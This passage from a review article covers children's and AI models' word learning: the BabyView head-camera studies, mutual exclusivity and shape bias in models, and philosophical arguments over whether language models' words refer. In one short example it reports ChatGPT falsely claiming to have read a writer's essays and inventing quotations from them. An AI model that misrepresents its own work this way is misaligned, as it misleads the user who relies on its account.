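Vong and Lake think the number of utterances that match what the child is looking at matters most. They used CLIP to count these, and found 9,320 well-matched pairs in the boy's training data and between 3,200 and 3,600 for each of the other children. The counts rank the children in the same order as the scores on the children's own scenes. However, the child with 3,514 matched pairs scored nearly as high as the boy with 9,320, and three children are too few to establish a pattern.

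### The BabyView study

In October 2026, Frank, Tan and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*. They used BabyView, a growing collection of head-camera video. Their English-language sample contained 2,441 hours from 48 children, which yielded about 1.69 million pairs of frames and utterances.

Frank and colleagues separated learning to see from learning what things are called, which earlier studies had combined. They trained the image encoders first and then froze them, so that only the numbers representing each word and one connecting layer could change. They compared two sets of encoders with the same design, one trained on about 1.7 billion internet images and the other on 9.7 million frames of BabyView video. Neither set learned from captions or labels, so even the internet-trained encoders had no information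 linking balls to the word "ball".

In a test of 60 common objects, similar to the one Vong and colleagues used, the model with the largest internet-trained encoder chose the right photograph 81.6% of the time. That is the score expected from matching about three-quarters of the words correctly and choosing at random for the rest. Models with BabyView-trained encoders did better than chance when they had enough data, but scored far lower at every amount of data, in line with Vong and Lake's results.

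To find the cause of this gap, Frank and colleagues tested whether the BabyView encoders could tell the test objects apart. When the researchers compared each test photograph with the average of its category, all the encoders sorted the photographs almost perfectly, though the averages apparently included the photograph being sorted, which made this easier. The result still suggests that the encoders handled the cluttered home scenes, in which the model had to learn the words, less well than the clean test photographs.

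The internet-trained encoders also did clearly better on a second test, made from 603 frames of BabyView video from homes where people spoke other languages. The researchers built it to check whether the internet-trained encoders had an unfair advantage on the first test because its photographs resembled internet images. The BabyView encoders had been trained on the videos used in the second test, and the internet-trained encoders had not.

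The comparison doesn't show why children's video produced weaker encoders. The internet collection had about 175 times as many images, and people had curated it. Head-camera video may be poor material for learning to see, or 2,700 hours of it may not be enough for this training method. Infants may also inherit some visual abilities that these encoders had to learn.

Several other changes made little difference. Models trained on video from one or a few children did as well as models trained on the same amount from many. The program normally matched each utterance to the best of 16 regions in the frame, which helped only modestly. Letting it choose among all the frames within five seconds of the utterance also helped somewhat, mainly with the internet-trained encoders. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) proposes going further by tracking objects through the seconds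 around an utterance and matching the utterance to the whole set of tracked objects.

A weak image encoder may also explain a poor result from May 2026. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained models entirely on an earlier BabyView release of 863 hours. Their contrastive model scored 53.4% on a two-choice test of nouns and adjectives, where guessing gives 50%. Its image encoder had learned only from BabyView, like the weaker encoders in the later study. The test was also harder because it deliberately included rare words.

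### How often speech matches what the child sees

Frank and colleagues call a pair referentially aligned if the utterance refers to something visible in the frame. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate every pair, and it rated 10% as aligned. The speaker named the thing in 7% of all pairs. Most of the other aligned pairs used phrases such as "look at that!"

Two people also rated 1,500 of the frames. When Gemini classified a pair as aligned, the human ratings agreed 88% of the time. Gemini missed some aligned pairs, and the researchers estimate that about 16% of all pairs are aligned.

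A different method gave a similar figure. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, used CLIP to compare frames and utterances from 19 of the BabyView children, and found that 12.6% of adult utterances closely matched the view. The figure ranged from about 8% to 16% across families. CLIP made some errors, such as giving "Should I get you a fork?" a fairly high score in a kitchen with no fork in view, because forks are associated with kitchens. But its scores predicted how often people could pick out the frame that belonged with an utterance.

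When Frank and colleagues trained their best model on only the aligned pairs, about a tenth of the data, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 88.8%. Removing those pairs from the full collection greatly reduced accuracy. The aligned utterances might have contained more of the tested nouns, so the researchers instead removed an equally large set of unaligned pairs with similar nouns and utterance lengths. Accuracy improved slightly, so the model gained little from hearing a noun when the object it named was out of view.

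The model reached 88.8% with some outside help, because Gemini, which selected the pairs, had already learned what the words meant. A child would have to recognize the useful moments in some other way, perhaps from a parent's gaze, pointing or tone of voice. The model reached 81.6% without this filter, so it can learn even when about nine-tenths of its pairs are uninformative.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues helps to explain how models can learn words when many captions don't match their images. They trained contrastive models on captioned photographs, varying how many of the captions were randomly shuffled. Accuracy on their test of nouns and adjectives was 68.8% with the original captions, 64.3% with three-quarters of them shuffled and 49.2% with all of them shuffled. Random mismatches tend to cancel out, while the true pairings all push the model in the same direction. Mismatches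 in a home are less random. A child may often hear about forks in a kitchen when no fork is visible, and these mismatches would not cancel out.

### Which words the model places together

Frank and colleagues also checked whether the model's words formed sensible groups, using the categories on the CDI checklist, such as animals, food and clothing. In nine of the ten categories, words were more similar to one another than expected by chance, although the model had not been given the categories.

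The researchers then compared the vision-based similarities of pairs of nouns with adults' ratings of how related the nouns are, and found a correlation of 0.31. Word2vec, an older program that learns only from which words occur near each other, had a higher correlation of 0.45 when trained on the same utterances. The vision-based similarities still predicted the ratings after the researchers controlled for word2vec's similarities, so the images had added information that the word patterns lacked.

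A model trained only on aligned pairs was better at picking out objects than the model trained on all the data, but its similarities matched adult ratings less well. The unaligned utterances were therefore useful for learning similarities. For example, "Do you want milk or juice?" can help a learner group the two drinks even when neither is on the table.

### Learning curves

To compare the models with children, Frank and colleagues converted the amount of training data into the time a child would take to hear it. They assumed that a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year and hears 697 utterances an hour, the average in their recordings. By this estimate, the full collection represents about seven months of experience.

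They estimated children's scores from parents' reports in Wordbank, using 40 of the tested words. If parents report that a share *k* of the children know a word, the expected score on a test with four pictures is

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

because a child who doesn't know the word would guess. If 20% know it, the expected score is 40%.

The models began to improve with little data and then progressed gradually. Children knew few of the words at 12 months, although they had already been awake for more hours than the whole collection contained, and then learned very quickly during their second year. On a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, the best model reached only 48%, and the children's scores again rose much more steeply than the models'.

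Some of this difference probably comes from how the researchers measured learning. Parents often miss early comprehension, as looking tests with six-month-olds showed, so the children's slow start may partly reflect what parents missed. The model also began with a finished visual system, while a newborn's is still developing. Each point on the model's curve is a separate model that went through its data 20 times in random order, so the curve does not follow a single learner through time.

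These problems don't obviously explain the children's rapid growth in the second year. Frank and colleagues suggest that memory, attention, social understanding and knowledge of objects all improve during that time, so children learn more from each new experience. The models, by contrast, learn in the same way throughout training.

### Consequences for theories of word learning

The BabyView study is good evidence that cross-situational learning can work, at least to some extent, in real homes despite the clutter. A learner that can already see well can pick up the names of many common objects from recordings of ordinary family life, without any rule about what names mean or any understanding of other people.

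Vong and colleagues concluded that built-in assumptions, such as mutual exclusivity, are not essential for real progress in word learning. The later study makes this conclusion harder to assess because so much depended on the image encoder. An encoder that represents balls as whole objects and groups them by shape excludes many of the possible meanings Quine raised before the model receives a word. Frank and colleagues also connect such representations to the whole-object assumption and the shape bias. The model has no rules about names, but its image encoder may limit what a word could mean in some of the same ways.

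As Vong and colleagues acknowledge, the recordings also contain social help, because the child's actions and attention affect what the camera records and what parents name. A model can therefore learn names without understanding anyone's intentions, because the parent and child have already paired the word with the object.

The test is also easier than Quine's problem. A model can choose a ball over a shoe, a lamp and a cake just by associating "ball" with round things or with toys. The models didn't have to distinguish a rabbit from its ears or its color. All the words tested were concrete nouns, the easiest words to learn by watching.

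Even a perfect score would not show that children learn in this way. The models received typed words, revisited the same moments repeatedly, and adjusted thousands of associations at once. A child who kept only one guess about each word could learn from many of the same informative moments. The finding that a small share of utterances accounts for most of the learning is as consistent with that account as with gradual counting. Frank and colleagues describe their study as a test of whether the strategy could work, and say that the models are not meant to be realistic models of a child's mind.

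### Mutual exclusivity in neural networks

Children might learn their assumptions about names, so researchers have looked for the same assumptions in trained neural networks. One of them, mutual exclusivity, is difficult to test in models that take typed words as input. These models represent each word as a list of numbers that stay random until the word appears in training, so a test with a new word would only compare trained numbers with random ones. A model that takes speech as input avoids this problem because it can process any new word as another pattern of sound.

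In *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias*, Nortje, Oneață and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on spoken words and photographs for 13 familiar things, including elephants and clocks. They then played it a new word, such as "guitar", and showed it a guitar and an elephant. Four versions of the model chose the guitar between 55.9% and 60.3% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random. The two versions whose vision component had already been trained on other images did best.

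Nortje and colleagues found that the model represented familiar and new things in clearly separate areas. Contrastive training probably contributes to this, because it pushes pictures of elephants away from words other than "elephant" but has not pushed the guitar away from any word. The preference therefore does not require a rule that a thing can have only one name. It is also weak, since 60% is not far above chance, whereas children who know "truck" usually choose the unfamiliar gadget.

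Learning a second language seems to weaken the preference in models, as it does in infants. *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (2025) reports that models that learned two languages generally had a weaker preference than those that learned one, with some exceptions.

### Shape and the limits of a name

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied how far vision-language models extend a new name. They generated images of 90 things, of which 30 were familiar, 30 combined familiar things or materials, and 30 were entirely new. They gave each an invented name, then altered its image in up to 20 steps by removing parts, bending its shape, or changing its color, texture or background. Five models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 30 adults rated on a scale of 1 to 7 whether the original and the altered image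 could share the name.

Both people and models were least likely to extend the name when the object had lost or gained parts or changed shape. Color and background mattered much less. This resembles children's shape bias, and Tür and colleagues contrast it with earlier image classifiers, which relied more on texture. But the edits were not equally large, so removing a leg may simply change an image more than tinting it does. The usual test with children avoids this problem by making them choose between an object that matches the named one in shape and another that matches it in material.

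The models also extended names too far. After ten steps of removing parts or bending the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. Some of this was a general tendency to give high ratings. Qwen2-VL, one of the models, gave a rating of 6 to 30% of pairs of completely different objects.

In a separate task, the models had to name the altered object. They used the invented name least for familiar things, so a model that had just learned to call a chair a "blomwich" would often go back to "chair". Tür and colleagues compare this to mutual exclusivity. But the models did not have to work out which of two objects a new word referred to, so the result may only mean that the usual name competes strongly with the new one. All five models had learned from enormous collections of images and text, so their preference for shape doesn't show that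 a child's experience is enough to produce it.

### Do pictures help small text models?

If seeing things helps a learner understand words, pictures should help a text model trained on little data. *Language with Vision* (2022) found that pictures substantially improved word representations learned from small collections of text, but were unnecessary with very large ones.

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, trained models on between 4,300 and 2.1 million captions of images from the web. Some models learned from the captions alone, and others learned from the images with their full captions. A third group learned from images paired with one word from the caption at a time, so they could not use the surrounding words.

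When trained on little data, the models that learned single words with images were better than text-only models at judging how related two words are and at predicting features of things, such as that apples are edible. They were worse at identifying parts of speech and at distinguishing relations such as synonyms and opposites, as expected of models trained on words in isolation. By 50 million tokens, the text-only models matched or outperformed them on all of these tests.

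Combining images with full captions helped the models very little, although it should have given them the advantages of both. One contrastive model learned less about relatedness and features from full captions than from single words. When a caption mentions a dog, a beach and a ball, the model can match it to the right image without working out which word refers to which thing.

Lin and colleagues found no gain from children's video either. They trained text networks on BabyView transcripts, tested them on grammar and word meaning, and then trained them further with the matching images. The average score fell from 72.4% to 71.4% for one type of network and from 58.8% to 54.6% for another. The images gave essentially no benefit even on a test about the visible properties of things. The poor match between speech and video cannot fully explain this, because training with well-matched captions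 and photographs hardly helped either.

These failures may reflect the training methods more than the value of pictures, since Frank and colleagues' images contained information about word meanings that the transcripts lacked. Vong and Lake also found that models trained both to match images and to predict the next word agreed better with people's judgments of word similarity than models trained only to match images. But sight may matter less for meaning than it seems to. Zhuang and colleagues point to research showing that adults blind from birth have a rich understanding of words for things that other people know by sight.

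## Whether a model trained only on text can refer

Researchers tested the models in the last section by having them match words to pictures. A model trained only on text can't take this test, so the debate about whether its words refer to anything draws on philosophy as well as experiments.

Suppose a text model writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", an example that Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Giuseppe Peano was an Italian mathematician, but Kurt Gödel proved this result, so a student who wrote the sentence would be saying something false. When a model writes it, we can ask whether the sentence means anything, whether "Peano" refers to the man, and whether the model understands what it wrote.

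A model's words could have meaning without referring to anything, or without the model understanding them. "Unicorn" has a meaning but no referent, and someone who doesn't know Swahili can copy out a meaningful sentence in it. Mandelkern and Linzen also separate whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself uses them to refer, and they discuss only the first question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

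### The argument from form

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols could have a meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who interpret them. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese would find that each definition led to more symbols they didn't understand. According to Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Harnad was criticizing older AI programs that manipulate symbols by rules. Harnad thought the problem could be solved, and suggested combining such programs with neural networks.

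Bender and Koller (2020) apply a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk because the islander reads meaning into its replies. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are. It also couldn't pick out a coconut, however well it used the word. The octopus has less evidence than Quine's linguist, who could see the rabbit when he wondered what "gavagai" meant.

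The argument has four premises:

1. A text model learns only from form, the observable marks or sounds of language.
2. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language. Bender and Koller define it as the relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate.
3. Form doesn't determine that relation, since people could have used the same strings to communicate other things.
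4. A learner can't discover something that its data leave undetermined.

Bender and Koller conclude that such a model could never learn meaning, however much text it read.

### Meaning from relations between concepts

The second premise is disputable. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, note that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although there is nothing to point at. Even a concrete term like "postage stamp" doesn't seem to get its meaning from the stamps we have seen. We could recognize a stamp made of glass, or one that existed only online, because we know that a stamp is something you buy to get a letter delivered.

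Piantadosi and Hill therefore favor conceptual role theory, in which a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. In physics, for example, force equals mass times acceleration. The equation doesn't define any of the three terms by itself, but someone who knows how they are related knows a good deal about what each one means. Text could teach such relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, much as the moon's movements reveal gravity because gravity causes them. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, which matters for some words and not for others.

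Researchers have used color to test how much of this structure text contains. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues measured how similar color words were to one another inside text-trained models, and found that these similarities matched a map of human color perception more closely than chance would predict. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick later gave models a few examples that paired color names with numerical color codes, and asked them to name other codes. They also showed models what "left" meant in a small text grid, then asked about "right". Small models mostly failed, but the largest version of GPT-3 could extend the examples to some words it had not been shown.

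Web pages often list color names beside their codes, so GPT-3 might have memorized the pairs. Patel and Pavlick therefore also shifted all the codes consistently, which preserved the relations between colors but made memorized pairs useless. The largest model did better with the shifted codes than with randomly scrambled ones, as would be expected if it was using the relations.

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found a similar result for geography. A simple formula could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from Llama 2's internal representation of its name. The researchers had to fit the formula using the true coordinates of other places, so they supplied the link between the model's representations and real locations.

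A small example shows why such a link is needed. Suppose a text model has learned that red, yellow, green and blue form a ring, with red between yellow and blue and opposite green. There are eight ways to match the words to the four real colors, because "red" could match any of them and the ring could run in either direction. Labeling a red patch "red" leaves two possibilities, and also labeling a yellow patch "yellow" leaves one. Real colors are less evenly spaced, which would rule out some of the eight before any patch is labeled. The text can supply almost all the relations between the colors, and the labeled patches then fix what the words refer to.

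Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make a similar objection even about the word "and". Someone who means "and" treats "A and B" as true only when both parts are true. An electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with high and low voltage in place of true and false, but it isn't combining statements, so the pattern alone doesn't settle what the related things are. The color and map experiments are good evidence that a model learns much of the structure of human concepts from text, but they don't show how its words could come to refer to anything.

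### Borrowing reference from other speakers

The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. In Kripke's account, someone first names a person or thing, and other speakers then pass the name along. A speaker today can refer to Peano because her use of the name is linked to him by a chain of earlier uses. On this causal theory of reference, a word's history determines what it refers to.

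Putnam gave the example of a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech. If the speaker points at an elm and says "That's a beech", he is wrong. "Beech" must therefore refer to beeches when he says it, although nothing in his head distinguishes them from elms. He relies on people who know the difference to fix what the word refers to.

Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, which he called XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But our word referred to H₂O and theirs to XYZ, because each community had been talking about the liquid on its own planet.

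Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to language models by comparing two ways the sentence about Peano might appear. In one, ants walking through sand happen to trace the letters. In the other, a student named Luke texts the sentence after reading it in a short article, which is all he has heard about Peano. The ants' trail isn't about anyone, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his one belief about Peano describes Gödel. His use of the name refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of it goes back to the man.

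Neither Luke nor a text model has any experience of Peano. People wrote the model's training data while referring to things, so the data are more than bare strings. If the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, its "Peano" refers to Peano whether or not it can find out anything about him. Mandelkern and Linzen think that models' ordinary-looking use of language is evidence that they belong, but say they have no decisive argument.

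They support the idea with an imaginary person, Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and hold normal conversations, most of us would think his words referred to things outside the chamber. But Izzy has needs and a mind, and our willingness to say that his words refer may depend on that.

This argument can be right even if Bender and Koller are right that a model can't learn meaning from form alone, because Mandelkern and Linzen are asking what the model's words refer to, not what it can learn. The octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though the octopus could never find one, just as "beech" refers to beeches when someone who can't recognize them uses the word.

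However, causal chains suit some words much better than others. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept the argument for names such as "Peano", but ask what a chain for "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. "Here" and "now" depend on where and when someone is speaking, and a text model has no obvious location. They also object to the argument's starting point, because in their view only people refer, so Luke's text is about Peano only because Luke and his reader have minds that interpret it that way.

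### Does a speaker have to intend to refer?

Kripke added a condition to the chain. Someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, she is no longer talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this condition means that models cannot refer.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding. Young children refer to things without thinking about speech communities, so a speaker needs at most some implicit tendency to use words as others do. They leave open whether models have this tendency.

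Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, argues that models don't need an intention to preserve a word's reference. Kripke requires this intention to ensure that a speaker continues the old use instead of starting a new one. People are free to do either, so their intentions matter. Engineers build a model to use words as its training texts do, and Koch thinks this design preserves reference without any intention. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects the idea that a model joins a human chain of uses, but allows that a model's output can have meaning and be true or false.

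Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend a weaker kind of reference in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They suggest that a model's words can inherit reference from their source texts, just as a photocopy of a book gets its meaning from the book. By this standard, even a program that picked single words at random from a library could print "Shakespeare" and refer to the poet. The standard is so low that meeting it would not show whether the program had learned the word as a child does.

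A model's use of a new name is harder to explain as copying. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure and describe him. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who helped lead the French Revolution and was arrested and executed after the Terror. The description fits Robespierre. Nobody had used that name for him before, so they think the name could refer to him only if GPT-4 intended it to.

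Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own argument begins with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say she was wrong, although her sentence is true if "bat" means the equipment. She seems to have used the word for the animal because that is what she had in mind.

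They then argue that a model has nothing that could play this part. Tokens often don't match meaningful units, training rewards only predicting tokens, and the same kind of network could just as well be learning about proteins. They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the embedding that enters the network. Later layers adjust it to the context, so their representations of the two kinds of bat can differ.

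Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's thought experiments avoids this problem. In it, a community writes exactly the same strings as English speakers but means quite different things by them. A model trained on its texts would end up identical to one trained on ours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to patterns in text and not to meaning. But the two communities in Putnam's story also had the same beliefs about "water" while referring to different liquids. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's experiment shows that a text model couldn't identify which language it had learned, and a causal theorist would say that its words could still refer. The comparison with Putnam's story is incomplete, though, because people on both planets drink and wash in the liquid they call "water", while a text model has no direct contact with it.

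### The 2026 case for meaningful output

The argument took a different turn in June 2026, when Stone and Stojnić (2026) published *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They set out three claims that can't all be true:

- Chatbots' sentences are meaningful.
- Sentences are meaningful only if whoever produces them has intentions to communicate.
- Chatbots have no such intentions.

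Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for people as well as machines. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the cat family, but by a slip of the tongue says "Rats belong to the cat family." The sentence is false. If the speaker's intention determined what the word meant, "rats" would have meant cats and the sentence would have been true.

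On Stone and Stojnić's account, reference depends on which word the speaker's language system selected and whether that word has the right history. When a speaker says "rats" by mistake for "cats", the mental lexicon has activated "rats", which keeps its usual meaning. Stone and Stojnić think that language models also select words, since training leads them to represent the noisy kind of "racket" and the tennis kind differently. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose output counts as a move even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

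The same approach gives another explanation for Marion Starlight. If a friend who was unsure of their French history wrote that description while thinking of a different revolutionary, the description would still be about Robespierre. The name can therefore refer to him whatever GPT-4 intended, if it intended anything.

One of Stone and Stojnić's examples is a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Its replies included claims to have read every word of pieces it had not retrieved, and quotations of lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call those claims false only if we accept that the sentences meant something. They don't claim that ChatGPT itself meant anything by them.

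Hattiangadi and Schoubye had offered a different explanation the previous September. People read a chatbot's output as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz" meaning. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, readers take "bats" to mean the animals because that reading is the useful one. In the same way, someone could read the ants' trail as a sentence while knowing that no one wrote it. On this view Guinzburg was right to object, but strictly speaking she was objecting to her own reading of the text.

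The slip of the tongue is good evidence against requiring a separate intention for every word, but weaker evidence against requiring any intentions at all, because the speaker who says "rats" is still trying to speak English and make a point. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still require general intentions like these. But the ants' trail is a poor comparison for a chatbot. The trail resembles English by coincidence, whereas a chatbot writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain" because people used those words to talk about Madrid. That history makes it reasonable to say that the chatbot's words have their ordinary meanings and, for names at least, their ordinary referents, but it doesn't follow that the chatbot understands them.

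### Blind children and words for sights

Children also learn many words without encountering what they refer to. A four-year-old can talk about dinosaurs, and she learns about kings and the moon mostly from what people tell her. Blind children are a stronger test of this kind of learning, because sighted people usually learn words such as "red" and "look" partly by sight.

In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a girl named Kelli, who had been blind from infancy. At about three, she understood "look" to mean exploring something with her hands. When told to look up, blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back, while Kelli kept her head still and reached upward. She also distinguished "look" from "touch". She tapped an object when told to touch it without looking at it, and felt it all over when told to look at it. By about five she knew that color words apply to physical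 objects but not to ideas, although she couldn't tell what color anything was.

Larger studies suggest that blindness slows early word learning but has little effect on the kinds of words children learn. In 2024 Erin Campbell, Robin Casillas and Elika Bergelson compared CDI checklists for 40 blind children with those for more than 6,000 sighted children. The blind children were on average about half a year behind in the words they said, though the delay varied a lot between children. Their vocabularies contained much the same mix of nouns, verbs and other kinds of words as the sighted children's.

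Blind adults also know a great deal about sight. In 2019 Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind and sighted adults made very similar judgments about which verbs were alike in meaning, including verbs of seeing such as "peek" and "stare". But another study from the same laboratory found that blind people agreed with sighted people less about the color of animals than about their shape or texture, although color is easy to put into words. The researchers took this as a sign that blind people infer much of what they know about an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, and don't simply memorize what others tell them.

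These findings are evidence that someone can learn much about the word "red" without seeing red things, but they don't show that text alone would be enough. Kelli could hold a ball, hear where her mother was and ask for what she wanted, so most of her words were connected to things she had experienced. She could learn color words by relating them to a world she already knew. A text model has to learn every word without perceiving what it refers to, as Kelli did with "red".

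### Models that also receive images and sound

Many leading models now learn from pictures and recordings as well as text, so the first premise of the octopus argument is false for them. A model that has learned from labeled photographs of coconuts can pick out a coconut in a new photograph, which the octopus couldn't do. Piantadosi and Hill would expect such input to enrich concepts that already had some meaning. In Mandelkern and Linzen's view, reference doesn't require pictures.

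Giving a model pictures does less to answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that reference requires intentions. A model can receive an image of a bat without gaining an intention to communicate anything. Further training on people's ratings of its answers might help a little. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) suggest that such training could tie a model's output to facts about the world, because the ratings carry some information about whether the answers are right. But they doubt that models have the stable intentions, consistent with other goals and beliefs, that human communication involves.

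Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it connects words with scenes, as Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) did in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what was happening, such as "takes book from mother". They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the models began training with no information linking "book" in a note to "book" in speech.

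They then tested 100 common nouns from the CDI. A model might read a note that a child had asked for a new book, followed by the child's words "I love this", and the researchers measured the surprisal of "book" as the next spoken word. They repeated the test with other nouns in the note, such as "toy". The gain from the matching note was

gain = average surprisal after the other notes − surprisal after the matching note

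If "book" has a surprisal of 7 after the other notes and 5 after the matching one, the gain is 2. The gain grew during training in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. It stayed near zero in an older type of recurrent network, which compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size summary.

A word's two tokens might have been easier to link if they often occurred near each other. Early in training, counts of these co-occurrences predicted which words had the largest gains. Later, the counts predicted the gains less well, even as the gains kept growing. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned more than which tokens occur together. But they counted a pair whenever both tokens appeared within the same stretch of 512 tokens, so the models could still have been relying on finer patterns of co-occurrence.

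Wu and colleagues next looked for the parts of a 12-layer transformer that made the link. Attention in each layer is divided into several heads, and some heads in the middle layers carried information from the noun in the note to the position just before the spoken word. They switched off these heads and, in a separate test, the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the average surprisal of the right word after a matching note.

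| Training step | All heads on | Linking heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| 10,000 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
| 20,000 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

The linking heads became more important as training went on, while random heads made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the model used the linking heads to get from the note to the word. However, the notes are also text, so the experiment shows how a model connects one symbol to another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the links a form of symbol binding.

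They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. A network trained only on uncaptioned images turned each photograph into input for the language model. For the mismatched condition, an image generator painted over the object in question. The model again predicted the right word better when the object was there, though the effect was slightly smaller. Late in training, switching off the linking heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. This model had learned to get from an object's appearance to its name, which a text-only model cannot do. That comes much closer to what Harnad had asked for.

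## Learning words through grammar and conversation

Pictures can help a learner with "ball" and "book", but some of a child's first words don't name anything visible. A toddler says "more" to get more milk and "all gone" when she has finished it. To learn such words, she has to notice how people use them. For verbs such as "want" and "think", the rest of the sentence is often the best clue to the meaning.

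### Whole expressions first

Usage-based theory holds that people learn a language from the particular utterances they hear, using general learning abilities such as memory and categorization. Michael Tomasello, Joan Bybee and Heike Behrens are among its best-known advocates. In Tomasello's version, a child works out what someone is trying to achieve with an utterance and learns the whole utterance as a way to achieve it. She may say "lemme see" long before she knows that it contains "let" and "me". After hearing "Where's the ball?" and "Where's the cat?", she has a frame, "Where's the X?", that she can fill with other words. Later she notices what "Mommy kisses X" and "Daddy pushes X" have in common and starts to form a general pattern for one person acting on another.

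Bybee distinguishes two effects of frequency. Hearing the same form many times strengthens it in memory, which helps "went" persist even though "goed" would be more regular. Hearing a pattern with many different words makes it easier to extend to new ones, so children add "-ed" to verbs they have just learned.

Usage-based theorists and nativists, who follow Noam Chomsky, disagree about what linguistic competence is. Nativists see it as a system of abstract rules, partly inborn, which limits on memory and attention may keep a young child from showing in speech. Usage-based theorists see it as a store of expressions and patterns, some general and others tied to a single word. A two-year-old who says "I want juice" may know how subjects, verbs and objects combine, or she may know only the pattern "I want X".

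### How general are a child's first sentences?

Tomasello's main evidence came from a diary of his daughter's speech in her second year, which he published in 1992. She used most of her verbs in only one or two kinds of sentence. She used "cut" only in "cut X", but she used "draw" in several kinds of sentence, such as "draw X on Y" and "draw X for Y". A child with a general rule for verbs should have used the two in more similar ways.

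Experiments with invented verbs supported the same conclusion. In 1999 Nameera Akhtar taught children new verbs in word orders that English doesn't use, as in "Elmo the car gopping". Two- and three-year-olds copied the odd order about half the time, while four-year-olds usually corrected it. The younger children sometimes corrected it too, which suggests that they already had some weak general knowledge of English word order.

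In 2013, Charles Yang raised a serious objection to the evidence from children's speech. Other researchers had found that young children use few nouns with both "a" and "the", and concluded that the children lacked a general rule for articles. Yang pointed out that most words in any sample are rare, and a noun that appears only once can't occur with both articles. Many nouns also favor one article, as "bathroom" favors "the".

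Suppose a child has a fully general rule for using "a" and "the", and that each noun takes "the" two-thirds of the time. If she says a noun twice, the chance that she uses both articles is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/9. In a sample of 60 nouns that occur once and 40 that occur twice, only about 18 of the 100 should occur with both. Yang's more careful version of this calculation closely matched the children's speech. Even in a large collection of published English prose, whose writers had undoubtedly mastered both articles, only about a quarter of the nouns occurred with both.

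Julian Pine and colleagues replied the same year by comparing children with their own caregivers, using the same nouns and samples of equal size. The children still used fewer nouns with both articles. In 2017 Stephan Meylan and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for rare words and found that one intensively recorded child used articles more flexibly as he got older. Smaller collections of speech were less conclusive. The fairer comparisons therefore suggest that some early knowledge is tied to particular words, although a narrow range of sentences is weak evidence of this by itself.

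### How vocabulary and grammar grow together

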